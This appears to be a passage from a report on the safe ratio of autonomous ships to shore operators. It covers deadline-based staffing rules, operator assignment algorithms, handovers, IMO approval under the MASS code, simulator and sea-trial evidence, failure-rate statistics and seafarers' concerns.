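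Suppose each call takes five minutes, of which she spends the first two getting oriented, and she answers the calls one after another. With *k* ships, she has to deal with *k* − 1 of them before she turns to the last, and then needs two minutes to understand its situation. She is ready to act on it after

5(*k* − 1) + 2 minutes

This must not exceed the response deadline *D*, so *k* is at most 1 + (*D* − 2)/5, rounded down. The deadlines below are illustrative, as are the five- and two-minute figures.

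| Waters | Deadline | Ships allowed | Last ship reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 30 min | 6 | 27 min |
| Coastal traffic | 12 min | 3 | 12 min |
| Port approach | 3 min | 1 | 2 min |

Fan-out gave the same three numbers earlier only because of the values chosen for both examples. It uses average times, while this rule calculates the longest wait.

In the coastal case, an operator with three ships reaches the last one exactly at the deadline. Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition requires her to reach it sooner, so a cautious centre would assign her two ships.

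The results also depend heavily on how long it takes to get oriented. If the work itself always takes three minutes, the rule gives these numbers of ships:

| Time to get oriented | 30-minute deadline | 12-minute deadline | 3-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min (upper end of Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 min (assumed above) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2.9 min (average emergency in Wróbel and colleagues' survey) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
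| 10 min (slowest emergency in the survey) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The zero means that even an operator with a single ship would be too slow, so the ship would need somebody watching continuously. The choice between assuming an average operator and a slow one therefore matters more than most improvements to the automation would. A safety rule is better based on the slow end, preferably measured with trained operators at their own desks.

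A worst-case rule should also use a cautious estimate of the time spent on each ship, not an average. If one of the six ships in open water takes 15 minutes instead of five, the operator reaches the last ship after 37 minutes, seven minutes late.

When ships have different deadlines, the order in which the operator answers calls matters. An operator with one coastal ship and five in open water can still meet every deadline if she takes the coastal ship next whenever it calls and no ship calls twice. At worst, she has just started on another ship and reaches the coastal one after seven minutes, within its 12-minute deadline. A ship in a port approach can't wait seven minutes, so it needs its own operator, like the ferry in the fan-out example.

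The rule allows for a shared cause, such as fog, that can make all six ships call at once. Without that risk the rule might be too strict, because six ships with unrelated problems will hardly ever call together.

### Planning the watch ahead

To use such a rule, the centre needs a forecast of how many ships will be in each kind of water. It can get arrival times from the ships' schedules and update them with their positions. Weather forecasts would show where poor visibility may shorten deadlines, and position reports from other vessels would show where traffic is building up. Software could then work out how many operators the centre needs. For an invented fleet of 12 ships, with each operator supervising ships in only one kind of water:

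| Time | Open water | Coastal traffic | Port approach | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 20:00 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 22:00 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The centre needs three operators at 18:00 and six at 22:00, although the fleet hasn't grown. Unless the extra three can start their shift at 22:00 or have other useful work before then, the owner pays for six all evening and saves little.

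The centre could also reduce the peak. A ship 60 nautical miles from port arrives an hour later if it slows from 12 knots to 10. If its berth is still free then, the delay may cost less than employing another operator. In his 2018 paper, Rødseth also suggests planning passages through narrow waters so that autonomous ships don't meet larger vessels there.

Software for parts of this planning already exists in other fields. *Assessing cognitive load distributions for envisioned task allocations and support functions* describes an early TNO prototype, tried out on naval bridge tasks, that estimates each crew member's load under different divisions of work. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* presents two methods for scheduling when one operator should help each of several robots. One finds the best schedule for small and medium-sized problems, and the other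 is faster and finds a good schedule. However, unlike a ship that has reached its response deadline, those robots can finish their tasks without help, only more slowly.

Ships have to change operators before the busy phase begins. Suppose an operator has six ships and one of them is nearing port. She can keep that ship and pass on the other five, which takes 15 minutes if each briefing lasts three minutes. Or she can pass the one ship to a colleague who handles port approaches, which takes three minutes, but the colleague has to learn about a ship that is about to become difficult to supervise.

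Handing the ship over an hour early would give the colleague time to get to know it while little is happening. In the 30-hour voyage above, spending this hour at one ship per operator would lower the average from 3.5 to 3.2. That reduction seems acceptable, though nobody has tested whether an hour is the right length.

The centre also needs a minimum number of operators on duty, however quiet the forecast is. If all 12 ships are in open water, the rule allows two operators. But if one operator has to steer a damaged ship by hand for an hour, the other has to supervise the remaining 11. With three on duty, the other two would have five or six ships each. Even three operators aren't enough if fog cuts every deadline to 12 minutes, because the 12 ships then need four. The fourth could be on call, but only if the forecast gives enough warning for them to reach a desk.

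### How TNO's algorithm assigns ships to operators

Deciding which operator should take which ship gets complicated in a large centre. *Dynamic Task Allocation Algorithms within Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control* (Brug, Van Der Waa and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm developed at TNO that assigns the supervision of many autonomous operations to suitable operators. It considers how much work each operator can handle and how evenly the work is spread, and searches for the best assignment using iterative deepening depth-first search.

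A search of this kind first examines every one-step solution. If none is good enough, it starts again and allows two steps, then three, and so on. It follows one line of possibilities to the end before trying the next, so it needs little computer memory. In the following invented example, each step transfers one ship. Each operator can handle a load of 70, and the container ship's load has just risen to 60 because the ship is nearing port.

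| Operator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | Container ship 60, barge 25: total 85 | Container ship 60: total 60 |
| B | Tanker 35, bulk carrier 15: total 50 | Tanker 35, barge 25: total 60 |
| C | Coaster 30, ore carrier 20: total 50 | Coaster 30, ore carrier 20, bulk carrier 15: total 65 |

1. The algorithm adds up the loads and finds that operator A is over the limit.
2. It tries all 12 ways to move one ship. None works, because the barge would bring either colleague to 75 and the container ship would bring them to 110.
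3. It tries all 60 ways to move two ships. Two of them keep everybody within the limit.
4. It chooses the more even of the two, in which the barge goes to B and the bulk carrier goes to C.

The search tries single transfers first, so it never reassigns two ships when reassigning one would be enough. But in a centre like the one MUNIN planned, with 100 ships and 17 operators, the number of possibilities rises from 1,600 for one transfer to almost 1.3 million for two. Brug and colleagues report that their algorithm performed well on complex sets of operations, both in computing effort and in spreading the workload.

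They tested it only in simulated experiments, which can show that the calculated loads are balanced but not that people can work with the assignment. The algorithm also depends on an estimate of each ship's load, and a wrong estimate for one ship can make the whole assignment wrong. Limiting total load doesn't guarantee that operators will meet the deadlines, either. If operator B's tanker and barge both had three-minute deadlines, B could miss one of them with a load of only 60. A centre should therefore make the algorithm reject any assignment that breaks the worst-case rule.

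TNO planned to demonstrate the wider support system on cranes. TNO's *Autonomous detection and moving of containers optimises the European Short Sea Supply* (2023) describes the project's shore control centre, where several operators handle several loading and unloading operations at once. The algorithm has a similar task there, but mistakes are easier to correct because the system can trigger an emergency stop when somebody walks too close.

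*Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* describes the accompanying interface, which shows operators only a little about each operation at first and more detail as they need it. This suits a centre where ships are often transferred between operators, provided that the first screen shows the new operator what matters about an unfamiliar ship.

### What changing the ratio costs

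Information can get lost at each transfer. The operator who has watched the barge all evening may know that its left thruster responds slowly but forget to mention it. Even on a ship's bridge, where both people can see the same sea, ten of the 37 captains in Wróbel and colleagues' survey rated the handover in their most stressful emergency as only partly effective or ineffective. A ship that goes from an open-water operator to a coastal one and then to a port specialist is handed over twice on the way in and twice more on the way out.

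The algorithm should therefore move a ship only when the benefit outweighs the burden of handing it over. The model in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, by Giele, Mioch and colleagues, weighs a person's mental load against the effort of switching to a new division of work. Without such a trade-off, software that keeps evening out small differences in load could pass the same ship back and forth repeatedly. In the example above, B and C each get an unfamiliar ship so that A's load falls from 85 to 60. If A will be busy for only ten more minutes, it might be better for a colleague to help with the barge and leave both ships with A.

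Bad forecasts are more dangerous than unnecessary transfers. Suppose fog comes down earlier than expected on six ships in open water and cuts their deadlines from 30 minutes to 12. If they all call, the operator reaches the last one after 27 minutes, 15 minutes too late. She can't avoid this by handing over three ships at that point, because the briefings alone would take nine minutes. The centre therefore has to call in extra people when fog is possible, even though they will sometimes not be needed.

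Workload forecasts are still needed when a system measures operators' workload and moves ships when it gets too high, because such a system reacts only after the work has increased. If it averages heart-rate data over five minutes and the briefing takes three, help arrives after eight minutes, too late to meet a three-minute deadline. The system could also make things worse by giving another ship to an operator whose workload is low only because she has lost track of one. Measured workload is more useful for checking afterwards whether the forecasts were right.

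None of the simulator experiments with ships described earlier changed the number of ships during a run, so there is no direct evidence on how well operators cope with gaining and losing them. A useful experiment would start each operator with six ships in open water and pass five to colleagues as the sixth neared port. Some groups would make the transfers an hour ahead and others at the last minute. The experimenters would then create a problem on one of the transferred ships, where the new operator is more likely to miss it than on a ship she has watched from the start.

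## How can a safe ratio be justified and approved?

IMO's code for autonomous ships sets no maximum number of ships per operator. The owner must propose a ratio and convince the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, that it is safe. Calculations and simulators can rule out ratios that are clearly too high. Showing that a ratio is safe is much harder, because this takes hundreds of critical events without a failure, and a well-run ship has few such events.

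### What IMO asks of a centre with several ships

The code took effect on 1 July 2026. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The code is voluntary, so IMO uses "should" throughout.

Every ship needs a minimum safe manning document (MSMD), which lists the people required to operate it safely. Under the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a centre with several ships "should be issued with one MSMD per MASS" (maritime autonomous surface ship). The centre also needs a master plan for watchkeeping, which every flag state that issued one of the documents has to approve. Without the plan, an owner could list the same operator on six documents, each of which would look adequate on its own.

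If ships under three flags share an operator, three authorities have to accept the same plan. The strictest authority in effect sets the ratio, unless the owner moves the ships under that authority's flag to another operator.

Adding a ship can reopen the approval. IMO gives the example of a centre whose operators are approved to control one ship. If the centre takes on another, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval. The owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, but the flag state may decide how much work that involves.

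Other provisions limit the ratio indirectly. Staffing has to be sufficient for fallback states and emergencies as well as normal operation, so an owner can't justify six ships per operator by showing only that the workload is manageable on a quiet night. The application should also explain who does what in enough detail for the flag state to evaluate the operators' workload. But IMO doesn't set a workload limit or say how to measure workload, so two flag states could easily reach different decisions about the same centre.

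Another rule is that the master should be on board if anyone else is. One person ashore can therefore be master of several ships only if nobody is on board any of them.

### Flag states, class societies and other industries

Before the code, according to gCaptain, autonomous shipping relied on experimental approvals and arrangements with individual flag states. In Norway, Massterly worked up from approval for one ship to a trial with three. Other owners can use this process as a model, but it doesn't entitle them to the same ratio. An owner with ships registered in the United Kingdom or Japan has to ask that country's authorities what they will accept, because a flag state can be stricter than IMO.

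Class societies have their own rules. Neurohr and colleagues describe DNV's class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, which cover navigation, engineering, operations and safety separately. Each notation records how the ship performs the function and where people control it from, but not how many ships share an operator. DNV also has a guideline for approving new concepts and a standard for remote operators' competence. Like IMO, DNV aims for an autonomous ship to be at least as safe as a conventional one, which is sensible but doesn't specify the failure rate an applicant must achieve.

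A ship approved for remote operation may still carry a crew. *Next Generation Maritime Workforce Planning* (Rizvanolli and John, 2025) reports that Ocean Infinity was the first company to get DNV's approval for remote vessel operations. Its 78-metre ships are to carry 16 people for work that would typically take 50.

Some regulators limit how many drones or driverless taxis one person can oversee. US rules for small drones allow a pilot only one aircraft at a time unless the aviation authority grants a waiver. In its 2023 guidelines for driverless taxis, China's transport ministry set a limit of three cars per remote safety operator. Waymo's figures imply about 43 cars per agent. The gap between three and 43 probably has a lot to do with how much each job involves, so neither number is a guide for ships.

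### Counting the work and simulating the calls

The simplest way to test a proposed ratio is to list every task, who is qualified to do it and how long it takes. Rizvanolli and John, of the German research centre Fraunhofer CML, describe a system for this, SCEDAS, which draws on more than a decade of data and interviews from shipping companies. The software assigns tasks to qualified people, leaves them enough rest, and calculates how many people the ship and the shore control centre need. A planner can move a task ashore, or delete it if automation makes it unnecessary, and see the effect on both crews.

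Carnival Maritime has used SCEDAS to plan crews for cruise ships, which can have more than 3,500 scheduled maintenance tasks a year. For remote operation, Rizvanolli and John report only initial calculations with an industry partner. They also warn that automation needs more maintenance and servicing, which an owner could easily overlook when estimating savings.

Suppose each ship needs 55 minutes of checks and reports in an eight-hour watch, and the operator spends another 75 minutes on handovers and paperwork. With four ships she is busy for 295 of 480 minutes, or 61% of the watch. With five she is busy for 73%, which is above the 70% limit from the drone research, so the owner can drop the plan for five ships without running simulator tests.

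A task list can also show where one duty would leave another uncovered. In EMSA's *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (2023), senior navigators may supervise the whole fleet, and they also take direct control of a ship in an emergency. If only one is on the night shift, nobody supervises the fleet while that person is controlling a ship.

But the four-ship plan could still be unsafe, because the 61% covers only work the planner knows about in advance. Intervention requests add to that work, and sometimes two arrive at once.

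Simulating these requests fills part of the gap. The capacity models described earlier can estimate how often a ship would wait past its response deadline, but the estimates depend heavily on how often ships call. In the four-ship queue, the average wait was 3.2 minutes when each ship ran alone for 25 minutes before calling. If ships call after 12.5 minutes instead, the average wait is 6.0 minutes and the operator is busy 85% of the time. A flag state should therefore ask for results over a range of call rates, including some worse than the owner expects. Even then, the simulation assumes that the operator makes the right decision once she turns her attention to the ship.

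### Do operators step in only when they should?

Researchers have tested that assumption with traffic from Storfjorden, a fjord in north-western Norway, to see whether navigators intervene if, and only if, the automation is about to make a mistake.

Researchers chose eight difficult situations from records of 1,010 ferry crossings and recreated them in a bridge simulator. Seven navigators each went through all eight in random order, for a total of 56 runs. In each run, the automation of an 80-metre container ship detected a possible conflict and called the navigator to the bridge. A chart showed the planned route and the automation's proposed manoeuvre. The navigator had one to two minutes before the manoeuvre began, and could either take over or let it go ahead. Some proposals were good and others were poor or dangerous.

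Experts had judged beforehand which situations needed an intervention. The researchers could then calculate two scores:

- Sensitivity = interventions made in time / runs that needed an intervention
- Specificity = runs correctly left alone / runs that needed no intervention

A navigator needs both high sensitivity and high specificity. One of the seven navigators intervened in seven of the eight situations, including all four that needed it (100% sensitivity) and three of the four that didn't (25% specificity). Another intervened only twice and so missed at least half of the dangerous proposals.

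The navigators made good decisions when the traffic was simple and the automation's intentions were clear, but their decisions got worse in more complex traffic. All seven correctly took over in one situation, but in another, five took over needlessly. In the second situation, a ferry had given way to a cruise ship although the collision rules gave the ferry priority, which may have made the traffic harder to interpret. Navigators who said they understood the automation's reasoning were not clearly more accurate, so an owner can't use operators' confidence as evidence.

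Madsen and colleagues also tested seven final-year deck officer students in a full bridge simulator. They showed the students only a proposed route, to see whether they could understand the suggestion from the traffic situation alone.

An operator's sensitivity and specificity both affect how many ships she can safely supervise. Suppose the automation proposes 100 manoeuvres, four of them wrong, and her sensitivity and specificity are both 75%. She misses one of the four mistakes and takes over needlessly in 24 of the other 96 cases. If each takeover lasts five minutes, the needless ones take two hours, during which her other ships have to wait.

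The experiment tested one ship at a time, so it doesn't establish a safe ratio. Half of the runs needed an intervention, far more than on a ship with good automation, and navigators who see many bad proposals may become unusually suspicious. The method also leaves out situations on which the experts disagree, which are probably some of the hardest. But experimenters could extend it fairly easily by putting the same operators through the same situations with one, two and three ships, and noting at how many ships either score drops. This would give a flag state more direct evidence about a ratio than workload ratings can.

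### Estimating human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at each step of a task. The methods that Neurohr and colleagues review include THERP, which comes from nuclear power. In THERP, the analyst starts with an error probability for each step and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The probabilities below are invented.

| Error | One ship | Three ships, if each error becomes three times as likely |
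|---|---|---|
| Notices the call too late | 1% | 3% |
| Misunderstands the situation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Chooses the wrong action | 2% | 6% |
| At least one of these | 3.5% | 10.2% |

In this case, the analysis shows that better support for choosing the action would help more than a louder alarm. But the total for three ships depends almost entirely on the factor of three. With a factor of two, the total would be 6.9%. None of the ship experiments described earlier measured such a factor.

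RBAT, a tool that EMSA commissioned for autonomous ships, rates the risk of each scenario from the worst outcome, the safeguards against it and the ship's exposure to the conditions that allow it. The remote operator can count as a safeguard, and the analyst considers the operator's response time and workload. Neurohr and colleagues point out that current approaches centre on the ship and treat the remote operation centre as part of it. This could be a serious flaw when ships share an operator, because separate analyses of six ships could each count the same person as available, although she can rescue only one ship at a time.

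Operators can help find such problems before the centre is built. *Risk assessment in the design phase of maritime autonomous ships* (Hoem, 2022) presents a method that considers operators' capabilities together with the technology's, and tries it on a prototype control screen for an urban passenger ferry. Hoem calls the method an initial framework that needs further testing.

### Trials at sea, one step at a time

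IMO recommends simulations before a full-scale test but says that simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing". A flag state can issue provisional certificates that let the ship and the centre start operating during the tests, for a limited period in a limited area. The owner must test the individual systems first, and the trial needs extra safeguards, such as a different mode of operation from the final one.

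A trial of a ratio might start with two ships with crews aboard, then move to three with crews, two without and finally three without. The owner and the flag state should agree beforehand on what would allow the next step and what would send the trial back to the previous one. If they decide afterwards, they will be tempted to explain away poor results.

Trials at sea can reveal problems that simulators tend to miss, such as a data link that drops out behind an island or an operator who is slow at four in the morning. A crew aboard makes the trial safer but can also make the shore operator look better than she is. To reduce this effect, the crew could stay silent unless the ship is in danger and record every time they have to help. Each intervention would count as a failure by the shore operator, even if the ship came to no harm.

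### How many events without a failure are enough?

Even if an operator handles 30 independent critical events without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about one in ten. This follows from the calculation used earlier for the eight NTNU takeovers. If *N* independent events pass without a failure, setting (1 − *p*)^*N* to 5% gives a failure rate *p* of about 3/*N*, which is 3/30 for 30 events.

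The last column below assumes that an operator has three ships and that each has one critical event a week.

| Critical events without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Time needed at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 weeks |
| 300 | 1% | Almost 2 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 19 years |

A single failure increases the number of events needed. With one failure in 300 events, the true failure rate could be 1.6%, and the centre would need about 470 events in total to show that the rate is below 1%.

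The events also have to be representative. If two operators repeat the same scenario 150 times each, the results are weak evidence of how other operators would perform or how these two would handle other scenarios. Software updates are another problem, since a new version may hand over control later or display less information. IMO calls for an additional survey after major changes to these systems, and the owner may also have to repeat some of the tests.

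A simulator produces events much faster than real operations do. At two events an hour, 300 take only 150 hours. But the operators know that something is about to happen, so they are likely to perform better than they would on a real watch. Unannounced drills on real watches would be a useful compromise. For example, a drill could simulate an engine fault on one ship while another is actually approaching port.

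Even a 1% rate of failed takeovers may be too high. With one critical event a week, a ship would have a failed takeover about every two years, and a fleet of 12 would have one about every eight weeks. A failed takeover needn't become an accident, though, because the ship can still enter a fallback state. If the fallback also fails in one case in 100, both fail in one event in 10,000, or once in about 190 years per ship.

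Proving directly that the operator and the fallback both fail in no more than one in 10,000 events would take 30,000 events without a failure. Proving a 1% failure rate for each separately takes about 300 events without a failure for each, which is feasible with simulators and test runs. This is the most promising way to reduce the number of events needed, but the two failures must be independent. If fog keeps the operator busy with other ships and also makes it harder for this ship to find a safe place to stop, the combined risk is much higher than one in 10,000.

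### Owners need higher ratios, and seafarers want proof first

Owners and developers argue that the savings from autonomous ships depend on sharing operators. Rizvanolli and John cite research indicating that these ships save money mainly through lower manning costs, and note that economies of scale grow as a centre manages more vessels. An owner who must keep crews aboard for years of trials pays for both the crews and the centre. Owners can also point out that nobody can gain experience with three ships per operator until someone is allowed to supervise three.

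Many seafarers want proof before crews get smaller. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of NTNU analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships and found 12 kinds of concern. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* quotes some of the answers. One respondent wrote, "Do not reduce staffing." Another said crews were already too small for a crisis, and a third said the ships "must be piloted over a long period with personnel on board". One wanted competent outsiders to assess safety and look critically at what the companies propose.

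Aalberg was surprised that many people were most worried about losing their own skills. A captain whose ferry always steers itself may lose the feel for handling it in bad weather. Similarly, a shore operator who rarely steers her ships will probably take longer to rescue one, which affects how many she can safely supervise.

The seafarers' demand for outside assessment is reasonable whatever their motive, because an owner who chooses the scenarios, runs the tests and benefits from a high ratio has too many chances to make the result look good. The seafarers have jobs to protect, and they were answering questions about automation in general rather than ratios, but most of their answers were constructive.

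Many researchers want people to stay at the centre of the system, while Aalberg sees parts of the industry pushing hard for technology to fix everything. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration, for instance, required minimal human intervention on the new autonomous ferries for the Lavik–Oppedal crossing. Class societies have become more cautious about unmanned ships. Kei (2026), writing for the American class society ABS in *MASS Momentum*, says attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones.

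The owners are right that full proof can't come first, because recording 300 critical events with three ships per operator requires somebody to run that ratio. But as the seafarers point out, this is no reason to remove the crews at the same time. Raising the ratio while people are still aboard costs the owner more, but it produces the missing evidence at much lower risk. Time-limited approvals would let a flag state withdraw a ratio that turned out badly without proving that it was unsafe.

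Owners could also share the work of collecting evidence. IMO expects to adopt a binding code by July 2030. It plans an experience-building phase before then, and its road map includes a common template and a repository for the data. Ten similar centres with 30 critical events each and no failures would together show a failure rate below 1%, which none of them could show alone. For this to work, centres would have to report every failure, and the template would have to record how many ships the operator was supervising during each event.
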